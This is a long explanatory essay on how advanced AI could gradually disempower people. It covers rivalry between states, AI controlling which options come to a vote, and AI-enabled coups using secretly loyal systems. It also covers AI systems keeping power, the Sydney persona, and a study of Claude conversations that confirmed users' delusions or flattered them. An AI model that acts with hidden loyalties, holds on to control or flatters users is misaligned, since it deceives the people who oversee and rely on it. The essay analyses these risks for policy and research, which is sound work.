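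Suppose a state spends a fifth of its output on its citizens' schooling, health and incomes. While people do the work, much of this spending pays for itself, and a rival that cut it would fall behind. Once machines do the work, the rival can spend that fifth of its output on weapons and data centres instead. AI has then removed the penalty for neglecting people, even though it has not harmed anybody directly.

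Schaeffer was unsure whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong", which is harsh but points to a real difficulty. The talk's premises are hard to deny, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on how strong the competition between states is. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and Costa Rica has survived without an army since 1948. But selection can also work through imitation, when governments copy rivals for fear of falling behind. *Technological Change and the International System*, which covers two hundred years, reports that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more rivals.

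Competition has changed the form of states before. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had an advantage over other forms of political organisation, partly because they could standardise weights and measures and rationalise their economies, which helped them fight wars. But competition need not reward states that neglect their citizens. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, observe that nations also fall behind when their social contract becomes outdated and their society cannot adapt. A government that had abandoned its citizens might have trouble noticing its own mistakes, although AI could perhaps detect them.

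The next speaker at the workshop, Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI, rebutted MacInnes using evolutionary game theory, the study of which strategies spread when successful ones multiply. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the players are states, and when there are only two, an equilibrium exists that maintains citizens' welfare. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* gives the two-state case as one example of the conditions under which welfare can survive.

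A textbook game with illustrative payoffs shows how two rival states could both keep protecting their citizens. Every year, states A and B each either protect their citizens or cut support for them to gain an edge. The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B protects | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cuts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, each does better by cutting whatever the other does, so both cut and get 1. But suppose they play repeatedly, and each protects its citizens until the other cuts, then cuts for good. Let *w* be the chance that the game continues after each round. A state that always protects can expect 3/(1 − *w*) in total. A state that cuts gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Protecting is at least as good when

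*w* ≥ 1/2.

This arrangement is more fragile with more states. If each state has a 5% chance of cutting in a given year, perhaps because of a change of government, the probability that none will cut is about 90% with two states but only 36% with twenty, and one cut may be enough to set off the rest. However, adding players does not always make cooperation harder. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* (2024) uses a different model and finds that considering only two actors rather than three overestimates the likelihood of war and underestimates peaceful integration.

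The illustration also relies on two assumptions that AI could undermine. The first is that the state that held back can respond. If cutting first gave a state a decisive military lead within a year, its rival would not have time to retaliate. The second is that governments prefer both populations being protected (3 in the table) to both being neglected (1). Rulers who neither cared about their citizens nor needed them would have no reason for that preference. A truce between states can leave a government free to treat its people well, but it does not give the government a motive to do so.

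### How people could lose decisions but keep their votes

Citizens could lose influence even if no government decided to take it away. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux (2026) model this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They work with decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a choice if their members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would take away this power. In a committee of nine that decides by majority, every group of five is a minimal decisive coalition. There are 126 such groups, and each member belongs to 70 of them.

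Moon and Boudreaux identify three mechanisms by which AI could reduce people's control:

- **Disenfranchisement.** AI replaces people in decisions. If the committee hands all its routine planning applications to an AI system, no group of members decides those applications any more.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems join the group that decides. If eight of them join the committee with a vote each, a majority is nine out of 17, so people can prevail on their own only if all nine agree. If a ninth AI joins, a majority is ten and they can't prevail without AI support.
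- **Agenda control.** People keep all the votes, but AI determines which options they vote on.

Agenda control is the hardest to see. Suppose the nine members must choose a use for an empty site. The city has received forty proposals, and an AI system shortlists two of them, an office block and a car park. The offices win by six votes to three. Seven of the nine members would have chosen housing over offices, but the AI left the housing proposal off the shortlist. The members still decide by majority vote, but even all nine together cannot choose housing. This can happen without the AI being hostile, for example if it has learned to favour proposals that bring in tax revenue.

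Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI's authority is spreading from one task to many. Falling override rates and shrinking decision times would both be concerning. The trend matters more than any single figure, because each step in handing over decisions may be reasonable on its own.

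Override rates are an ambiguous measure, however, because they fall both when people stop thinking about the recommendations and when the recommendations get better. They may also miss agenda control altogether. The committee voted freely on the options it had, so it never overrode anything. A more informative record would show how often members ask for a proposal that is not on the list, and what happens when they do.

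Moon and Boudreaux track the size, spread and make-up of the smallest decisive coalitions. In their formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A dictator fits, but so does a committee that decides everything by unanimous vote, since its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. The membership of the last coalition therefore matters as much as the number of coalitions left.

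Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a loss. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the influence people have at a given time from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, and counts a loss as an existential danger only when people can no longer revise the arrangement.

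Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* recounts how the Dutch government used automated systems to monitor welfare benefits with minimal human intervention, and more than 20,000 families faced false accusations of fraud. People had little influence over the individual decisions, and the victims suffered badly. But Dutch institutions could still hold ministers responsible, and the scandal contributed to the resignation of the whole government in 2021, though this came too late for many of the families.

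### Seizure of power by a few people

Citizens could lose influence gradually without anyone planning it, or someone could deliberately seize power in a coup. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the second possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many people's help. In August 1991, for example, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A leader who had AI systems in place of soldiers and officials would not face such refusals.

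They describe three ways this could come about. A head of state could openly deploy military and government AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army or the government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan the takeover, develop weapons and persuade or outmanoeuvre opponents.

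This argument requires only that soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped a coup by refusing to take part, and that machines might not refuse. It does not depend on the disputed history of voting rights. The danger could also arise sooner, since a coup could come soon after a country automated its army, even if most people still had jobs.

The two routes can combine. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, during which much of the military becomes automated and people lose touch with the state, followed by a coup or some other rapid loss of power. AI could also help prevent a coup. Forethought notes that better surveillance could expose a group plotting to concentrate power. But surveillance works best against plotters outside the government. If the plotter is the head of the government that runs it, it is more likely to expose the opposition.

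### Whether formal authority keeps real power

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems obey them. Kulveit replies that people often keep formal authority after losing real power, and gives the British monarchy as an example. Officials have collected customs duties for the Crown since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in setting the duties and could spend the money. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer sets its taxes or spends what it collects. People might likewise remain the official source of authority in a state whose AI systems did all the governing.

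One reply to Kulveit is that kings lost their power through violence and the threat of it, rather than by gradual drift. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed in 1649. Parliament's supporters drove out James II in 1688 and replaced him with a king who accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, a British king had good reason to agree when Parliament peacefully asked for more power. On this reading, the equivalent would be AI systems violently overthrowing some governments while the rest surrendered, which is much closer to the usual story of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

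The reply is right about the seventeenth century, but the British monarchy lost much of its power later and without violence. William IV dismissed a government in 1834, and no British monarch has done so since. That power lapsed because using it became unthinkable, not because of a war or a law. The history therefore partly supports both sides, since force settled who would win a direct conflict between king and Parliament, and the remaining powers then faded through disuse.

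In either version, though, the king lost power to other people who wanted it and organised to get it. Davidson asks what would take the place of those people in the case of AI. If government AI systems started to serve the state at the expense of its leaders, the leaders could presumably see this coming and change the systems' goals. If the systems served the state faithfully, they should pursue its official purposes, which include protecting its citizens.

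Kulveit answers that a government's AI has to be loyal to something. If it is loyal to the president, the country is a personal dictatorship, which the rest of the state and the public would resist. If it is loyal to the state as an institution, no particular person is in command, and the people nominally in charge end up approving whatever the AI proposes. This omits an arrangement that existing constitutions already attempt, in which officials must obey the law and several bodies can check one another. AI systems could in principle work under the same arrangement, but those bodies would still need people who understood what they were approving.

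Leaders might also understand the danger and go ahead anyway. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that a ruler could knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power, after which the AI does as it pleases. Others would then feel pressure to make the same bargain to avoid losing out in the meantime.

Ordinary citizens would have AI advisers as well, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. An adviser that really served its user could warn of a threat to voting rights years ahead. But he doubts that governments would let it help organise an effective campaign against them, and thinks the public might get only restricted versions. Even with perfect advice, people would have to act together, and he points out that many people saw the First World War coming and still failed to prevent it.

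## Culture, relationships and how people come by their values

An AI adviser that helps people get what they want may also change what they want. Economists usually take preferences as given and study how well markets satisfy them, but culture forms many of those preferences. Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. Their example is the modern Western belief that individual freedom is central to a good life, which would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier societies.

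Suppose people keep most of the wealth and all of the votes. Whoever makes the songs, news and conversation they grow up with will still influence what they buy and whom they elect. If AI systems took over most of that work, markets and elections could go on responding faithfully to preferences that the systems had helped to form. Surveys showing that people were satisfied would then be weak evidence that all was well, because their standards might have shifted too. (Whether such a shift would be a loss is a further question.)

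### How ideas spread, and what AI changes

Many researchers describe culture as an evolutionary process with three steps. People come up with new recipes, slogans and rules (variation), pass them on by teaching, imitation or publishing (transmission), and copy some more than others (selection). Ideas can become common without being true or benefiting anyone. Chain letters, for example, spread because they promise luck to readers who copy them.

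Which ideas spread depends on how people think and on the medium that carries the ideas. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews experiments in which less common ideas beat more common ones because they suited human thinking better. In other experiments, large groups that had no contact with each other invented surprisingly similar systems of categories from scratch. Social media's shift towards images and video has helped stereotypes spread, because pictures are more concrete and easier to remember than text.

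Because ideas depend on human minds, the harm they can do is also limited. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today. Kulveit and colleagues argue that beliefs that badly damage a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to others. They don't claim this protection is reliable, and some ideologies killed millions of people before collapsing.

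AI could change how ideas are produced, passed on and selected. It can produce and test thousands of versions of a message in the time a person takes to write one, which makes it easier to find the version that best exploits a human weakness. It can pass ideas on by recommending, summarising and discussing them, sometimes with other AI systems. It can also alter selection by favouring ideas that AI systems reproduce easily.

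Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of altered selection. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it lasted partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

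AI systems would not have to dominate culture to change which ideas win. Imagine two ideas that start out equally common. In each round, people pass on idea A 10% more often than idea B, while AI systems pass on B 30% more often than A. If AI systems account for a fraction *a* of all the passing on, B spreads faster when

0.3 × *a* > 0.1 × (1 − *a*),

which means when *a* is above one quarter. If AI systems did half of the passing on, B would make up about 91% of the total after 25 rounds, even though people preferred A throughout. These numbers are only an illustration, and the result depends on AI systems favouring different ideas from the ones people favour. If they passed on whatever people liked, A would win however large their share.

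The limit on harm could also weaken, since an ideology that AI systems kept in circulation could persist even if its human believers died. Even if selection still follows human tastes, Kulveit and colleagues fear that new hazards will arrive faster than people can learn to recognise them. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games.

They don't expect human culture only to decline. They compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools, wider audiences and closer contact with other tribes, but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. In the worst outcome, people would no longer understand or benefit from most of the culture around them.

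### Whether money protects people from harmful ideas

Davidson expects AI systems to favour much the same ideas as people do, because people will be paying for those systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that if people have far more money than AI systems, they will probably remain culturally influential too. He expects people to prefer dealing with AI that is good for their wellbeing. Even a culture that AI systems developed among themselves would come under pressure if people could see that it was hurting them. The argument depends on people continuing to own the wealth.

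Kulveit replies that culture is linked to the economy but has its own feedback loops, and that wealth does not protect people from bad ideas. For example, he says that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter, and through it the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times as rich as the people running them. Davidson answers that ideas that harm people usually also reduce those people's influence, so an idea that left its believers addicted to their phones would not spread through their success.

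Davidson's answer works for ideas that make people ineffective, but it gives more reason to expect people to keep their power than their wellbeing. An idea that made ambitious people miserable and hard-working could spread widely.

Davidson also points out that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. Duvenaud replies by asking why people already produce clickbait. He expects the owners to be shareholders in companies that compete for attention, and most shareholders mainly want a return. Duvenaud's argument seems stronger, since a tabloid's owners can profit from headlines they dislike.

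They also disagree about how much culture could change. Davidson notes that radical change often comes when an older generation dies, which would not happen here. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch, and that AI could put almost everyone in that position. Another co-author worries most about one idea winning, that it is good to give AI as much power as possible as quickly as possible. People who believed this might willingly give up their wealth and votes.

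Another reply to Kulveit accepts that AI systems might control most of the economy and fund 99% of all content, leaving 1% for groups that favour human interests. But there may be a limit to how engaging a film or an essay can be. If a modest budget gets close to that limit, spending 99 times as much gains the other side little, and people will choose the content they find more appealing. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because few writers on its own side were as witty. But with AI, the court could have found an equally witty writer who flattered it.

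The Voltaire example supports the claim that a small side could compete with a much larger one. But the aristocrats in it end up with the writer who flatters them, when they might have been better off listening to Voltaire. The reply also assumes that people can see both kinds of content, and a company that controls the recommendations could bury the 1% however engaging it was.

Music streaming is a partial test of whether producing more content attracts more attention. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, published in October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reports that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same proportion held now, real listening to AI-generated tracks would make up less than half a percent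 of all streams.

So flooding a market with content does not by itself capture the audience. But Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so the low share reflects the company's policy as well as its listeners' taste. Here people are deliberately steering culture, and another service could make the opposite choice. The figures also leave out songs that musicians wrote with some help from AI, and AI may influence music more through those songs.

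### Whether people prefer AI that is good for them

Davidson's argument depends on people recognising which AI is good for them and choosing it. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

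The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it leads a person to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come to believe wrongly that the land is scrub, drift into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't really their view, or submit an AI-written comment that misstates their position.

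Researchers can rarely see a stranger's real values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe case would be the AI confirming a delusion about a government plot (for beliefs) or a user trusting only the AI's moral guidance (for values). The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret. The rates by severity come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column comes from the paper.

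| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. The risk varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

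The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would meet that standard for every case except the severe ones. Finding no distorted value judgments is also weak evidence that there were none, because the method could detect them only if users recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation.

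The AI usually confirmed what users already believed rather than introducing new ideas. Users shared a suspicion about a partner or a theory about being watched, the AI agreed, and they built on its answer. In other cases, they asked for the exact words to send to someone they were dating, sent them, and came back for the next message. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency because most of them asked for the AI's judgment or for a message to send.

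Sharma and colleagues then looked at more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that were not their own, but above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. People seem to rate harmful conversations poorly only when they notice the harm.

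This weakens Davidson's argument but doesn't refute it. The users who leave ratings may be unusual, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer. Developers also don't have to give users whatever they approve of. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Its choices made such replies neither much more nor much less common, so it did little to encourage or prevent them.

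Among the rated conversations, those with potential for harm became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and fell again by the end of the period. These figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

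### Companions and loneliness

Kulveit and colleagues expect many people to turn to AI for company because it can offer unlimited patience and affection, which are hard to get from other people. A friend influences a person's values more than a search engine does, so the argument depends partly on how many people have AI friends.

Gallup surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the samples were nationally representative only in Kenya and South Africa, where Gallup interviewed people face to face. In the other 14 countries Gallup used non-random online samples, so the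 percentages may not hold for all young people there.

Having used AI as a companion is very different from depending on it. About 93% of the young people had a close friend they saw in person. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* adds that only 4% had digital friendships but no in-person friend. Many of those with an AI companion did not rate the relationship as high quality. The share who did was 45% among Australians and only 12% among Poles.

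After adjusting for other factors, Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting high loneliness than those who didn't. If 25% of other young people were very lonely, for example, about 36% of those with AI companions would be. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both.

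In Australia, by contrast, YouGov found that loneliness fell from 39% in September 2025 to 29% in May 2026, while people were using chatbots in more personal ways. This makes it less likely that chatbots are causing a large rise in loneliness across the country. It doesn't show that they reduce loneliness, since only 15% of Australians had shared personal thoughts or feelings with one.

American adults who use AI socially give a similarly mixed picture. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet interact socially with AI. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 of these users, 59% said that AI gave them the support they needed and 31% considered it a friend, yet 59% would rather talk with friends or family. More than a third said that their bot agreed with them too much. Many of these users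 therefore notice flattery, which gives Davidson some support, but they go on using the bot.

AI companions could matter politically even if they made nobody lonelier. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries and found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week, and 38% trusted AI to make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CIP concludes that whoever controls these systems has a new kind of soft power. Companies or governments would hold that power at first, so the survey is better evidence that a few people could gain cultural influence than that people in general will lose it.

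### Whether AI makes writing and opinions more alike

If millions of people take suggestions from a few similar models, they may start to write and think alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people were asked to write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could get one or several ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, with the largest gains among the least creative writers, but those stories were also more alike. Individual writers therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though it made the stories less varied as a group.

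People's writing can become more similar without their thinking becoming more similar. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, and with a model trained further on human feedback. Only the model trained on human feedback made the essays more alike, and the similarity came from the text it contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as those in essays written without a model.

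AI writing assistants can also shift people's opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey had shifted the same way. The survey came straight after the task, so the shift may not have lasted.

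How much an AI model persuades people can be hard to predict. The essay *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* describes a Google DeepMind study of manipulation in finance, health and public policy. When the researchers instructed a model to manipulate people, it used manipulative techniques much more often, but its effect on their beliefs and behaviour did not increase proportionally.

These experiments show that AI can influence what people write and, at least briefly, what they think. They test only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because a culture can become more uniform without becoming worse for people, and it can also become both more varied and more harmful. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could produce more extreme ideologies, which would mean more variety. Uniformity matters to their argument mainly because it leaves a society with fewer alternatives if the common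 view is wrong.

Predicting how culture will change may also get harder. Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both a mirror that researchers can use to measure culture and an engine that changes it. A model trained on the text of one period could forecast the arguments that political partisans would make in a later crisis. Guilbeault and colleagues expect such forecasts to become less reliable as people use the same kind of model to write those arguments.

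### Changed values and the ability to form them

Months of argument with an AI might lead a person to give up their religion, which would change their values. A person could also lose the ability to form their own judgments even if their values never change, for example if they can no longer decide whether to forgive a friend without asking an AI. Losing that ability would be more serious for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people who still have it have a chance of noticing a bad change in their values and reversing it.

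Sharma and colleagues measured what happened in conversations, and chose not to count every lost skill as a harm. Losing a skill counts only if people need it to see the world accurately, work out what they value, or act on those values. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense. The study's closest measure of lost ability is dependence. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with users saying things such as "I can't get through my day without you", but some of these people may have been struggling before they used Claude.

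AI can also help people to think for themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has described asking Claude to question him about a colleague he was annoyed with, so that he could see the dispute from the colleague's side. He then checked his new understanding with the colleague, and sometimes it was wrong. Clark has a stake in the product, but his example shows that the same system can support a person's judgment or replace it, depending on what the person asks for and how the developer trained it.

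Competition could discourage this more careful use. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. Suppose one columnist publishes five AI-drafted articles a day with little thought about whether she agrees with them, while another spends the day working out what she believes and publishes one. If readers and editors reward output, most of what people read will be the first columnist's articles, which express nobody's considered view.

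Researchers cannot tell from conversation logs or one-off surveys whether people are losing the ability to form values, because neither follows the same person over time. Anthropic suggests interviews, studies across many conversations and randomised trials. In a useful trial, researchers would give some people an AI assistant for a year, take it away, and compare how they and a control group handled a difficult personal decision on their own.

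## Whether human values can survive competition

Even carefully formed values can disappear if groups with other values grow faster. Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition has taken the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand. The people living in that future may still be quite content, since changes in how people live often change what they want too.

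This definition excludes competition under rules that somebody designed for a purpose, as when companies compete for customers or politicians compete for votes. It also excludes a compromise that leaves every side slightly disappointed, because the sides agreed to it. An evolutionary future could turn out well, since the definition concerns only how it comes about.

Assadi's main example is the spread of farming. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land with hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, according to the reviews from 1995 and 2009 that Assadi relies on. Nobody decided on the change to farming, so it was hardly a mistake, though the writer Jared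 Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race".

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that early farmers left no written accounts of their lives. Their bones can show that they were hungry, but not whether they thought a settled home was worth the hunger. Farming eventually led to cities and modern medicine, and few people today would undo it. But the example only has to show that a change this large can happen without anyone choosing it, and it does that fairly well.

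### Why the present may be unusually free

Modern societies seem to keep many values and practices that don't help them compete. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make them poorer. Some constitutions and religious customs have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

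The economist Robin Hanson thinks this freedom is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he describes the present as a brief period in which people can hold wildly false beliefs and impractical values, and act on them, without suffering much for it. A well-paid office worker can be wrong about almost everything outside the office and still eat, while a fisherman who lives from one catch to the next will go hungry if he is wrong about where the fish are. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live much closer to subsistence, as our distant ancestors did, and to have far less room for beliefs and values that don't help them survive.

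Incomes have risen because output has grown faster than population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per person doubles in about 35 years. Incomes could stop rising if technology approaches physical limits, since cooling a room or growing a potato takes some minimum amount of energy. Population growth could also speed up. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, but Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites, a Christian community with large families, who could eventually outnumber everyone else. This argument is weak by itself, because their children may leave or choose smaller families. Hear This Idea links to a research note arguing that inherited family size is not enough to keep a population growing.

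Digital minds are a better reason to expect a return to subsistence. These would be AI systems or simulated brains that do the work of people, and their owners could copy them very quickly. If output doubled every year, far faster than any economy has ever grown, but the number of digital minds doubled every month, then after a year 4,096 times as many minds would share twice the output. Each would have about a two-thousandth of what it had before. Copying would stay profitable until a new copy earned just enough to pay for its computing. At that point, a mind that spent a tenth of its time on music would earn too little to cover that cost.

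Assadi gives another reason to think that present conditions are misleading. Each new technology favours different practices, and for two centuries new technologies have arrived before competition could eliminate the practices poorly suited to the old ones. If technology eventually levels off, competition will have time to eliminate the practices poorly suited to it.

The best-known account of how competition destroys things people value is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander uses the name of an ancient god, to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, for situations in which competitors must give up something they care about to keep up with each other. For example, suppose all ten bakeries in a town close on Sundays. One opens and takes customers from the others, so the rest open too. The town buys no more bread than before and each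 bakery has its old share of customers, but no baker has a day off, and any baker who goes back to closing on Sundays will lose customers.

Alexander gives several reasons why such traps have not already ruined everything. Competitors may have resources to spare, and there are physical limits to what they can sacrifice, since bakers must sleep to keep baking. Competition often supplies things people want, such as bread. People can also coordinate, for example by passing a Sunday closing law. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three protections. For example, machines don't need to sleep, and the customers in an economy of machines might not be people. He thinks technology could make coordination easier or harder.

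Critics reply that this describes nearly perfect competition, in which anyone who passes up the smallest advantage fails. Most real competition is much looser. A bakery with unusually good bread can close on Sundays and keep its customers, and some bakers will keep an agreement even when they could get away with breaking it. The critics are right about the world as it is, but their reply is less convincing about a world of copied minds living at subsistence, where competitors would have no such slack.

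### Three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could let people choose their future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. States could also ban these practices by agreement, if multilateral coordination were strong. If defense had a strong advantage over attack, each community could ignore its rivals' practices, because they could not take anything from it.

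A world government could form by consent, much as the American states replaced their loose confederation with a federal constitution in the 1780s, though on a larger scale. It could also form by conquest if one country's economy grew much faster than the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take a country from 15% to nearly all of it. Nuclear weapons make conquest harder, since even a poor country that has them can do unacceptable damage to an attacker. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a small part of the time for which Earth can support life.

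Small groups can coordinate well without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were taking too many fish. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for starting places, and moved along one spot each day. They needed no police, because the person assigned to a spot would notice anyone else fishing there.

States find it harder to settle conflicts by agreement. The political scientist James Fearon observed that war destroys things both sides want, so they would do better to agree on the likely result and skip the fighting. One obstacle is private information. The United States could reveal where its nuclear weapons are to prove that they would survive an attack, but that would make them easier to destroy. Another is the difficulty of committing to a deal. If a country accepts 60% of a disputed territory as a fair reflection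 of its strength, nothing prevents it from using the extra land to demand the rest later.

Technology could help with both problems. Cryptography can sometimes let a state prove one fact without revealing others, and states could place large deposits with a third party that they would lose if they broke an agreement. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce a treaty. But they would have to trust the machines, and a programming contest in 2015 showed why this is difficult. Entrants had to write software that appeared to check whether a country was dismantling nuclear warheads but secretly let the country cheat. The winning program looked innocent, but it accepted objects containing very little nuclear material. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because the inner workings of a neural network may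 be about as hard to read as those of a brain.

The Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, illustrate defensive advantage. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but for thousands of years they could not reach the most remote islands, and some Andaman Islanders still live by hunting and gathering. The islanders kept their way of life without having to match the farmers' productivity or reach any agreement with them.

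Future communities might be similarly safe if they lived around different stars, because attackers would have to travel enormous distances and defenders might see them coming. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. But even a small object can devastate a planet if it travels fast enough, and a victim who didn't know who had launched it couldn't threaten to retaliate. Defence also doesn't help communities that haven't claimed any territory yet. If the first to reach a star could keep it forever, most stars might go to whoever cared only about getting there.

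### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the probability that they all fail:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi gives no estimates. If someone put the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, their product would be about 0.29. For the product to fall below 0.01 with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.21. That means being 79% confident that a world government would form, equally confident that states would coordinate strongly if it didn't, and equally confident in defence if both of those failed.

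The three probabilities depend on each other, so estimating them separately and multiplying could give a result that is too high or too low. If no world government forms because nobody can conquer anybody else, defence is probably strong, and the last probability should be low. If none forms because states deeply distrust each other, strong coordination is also less likely.

The result is a lower bound because none of the three conditions guarantees success. A world government might be foolish or allow practices it could have banned. The formula also assumes that humanity has not already gone extinct or lost control to AI. If the chance that it has is 20%, the 29% becomes about 24%.

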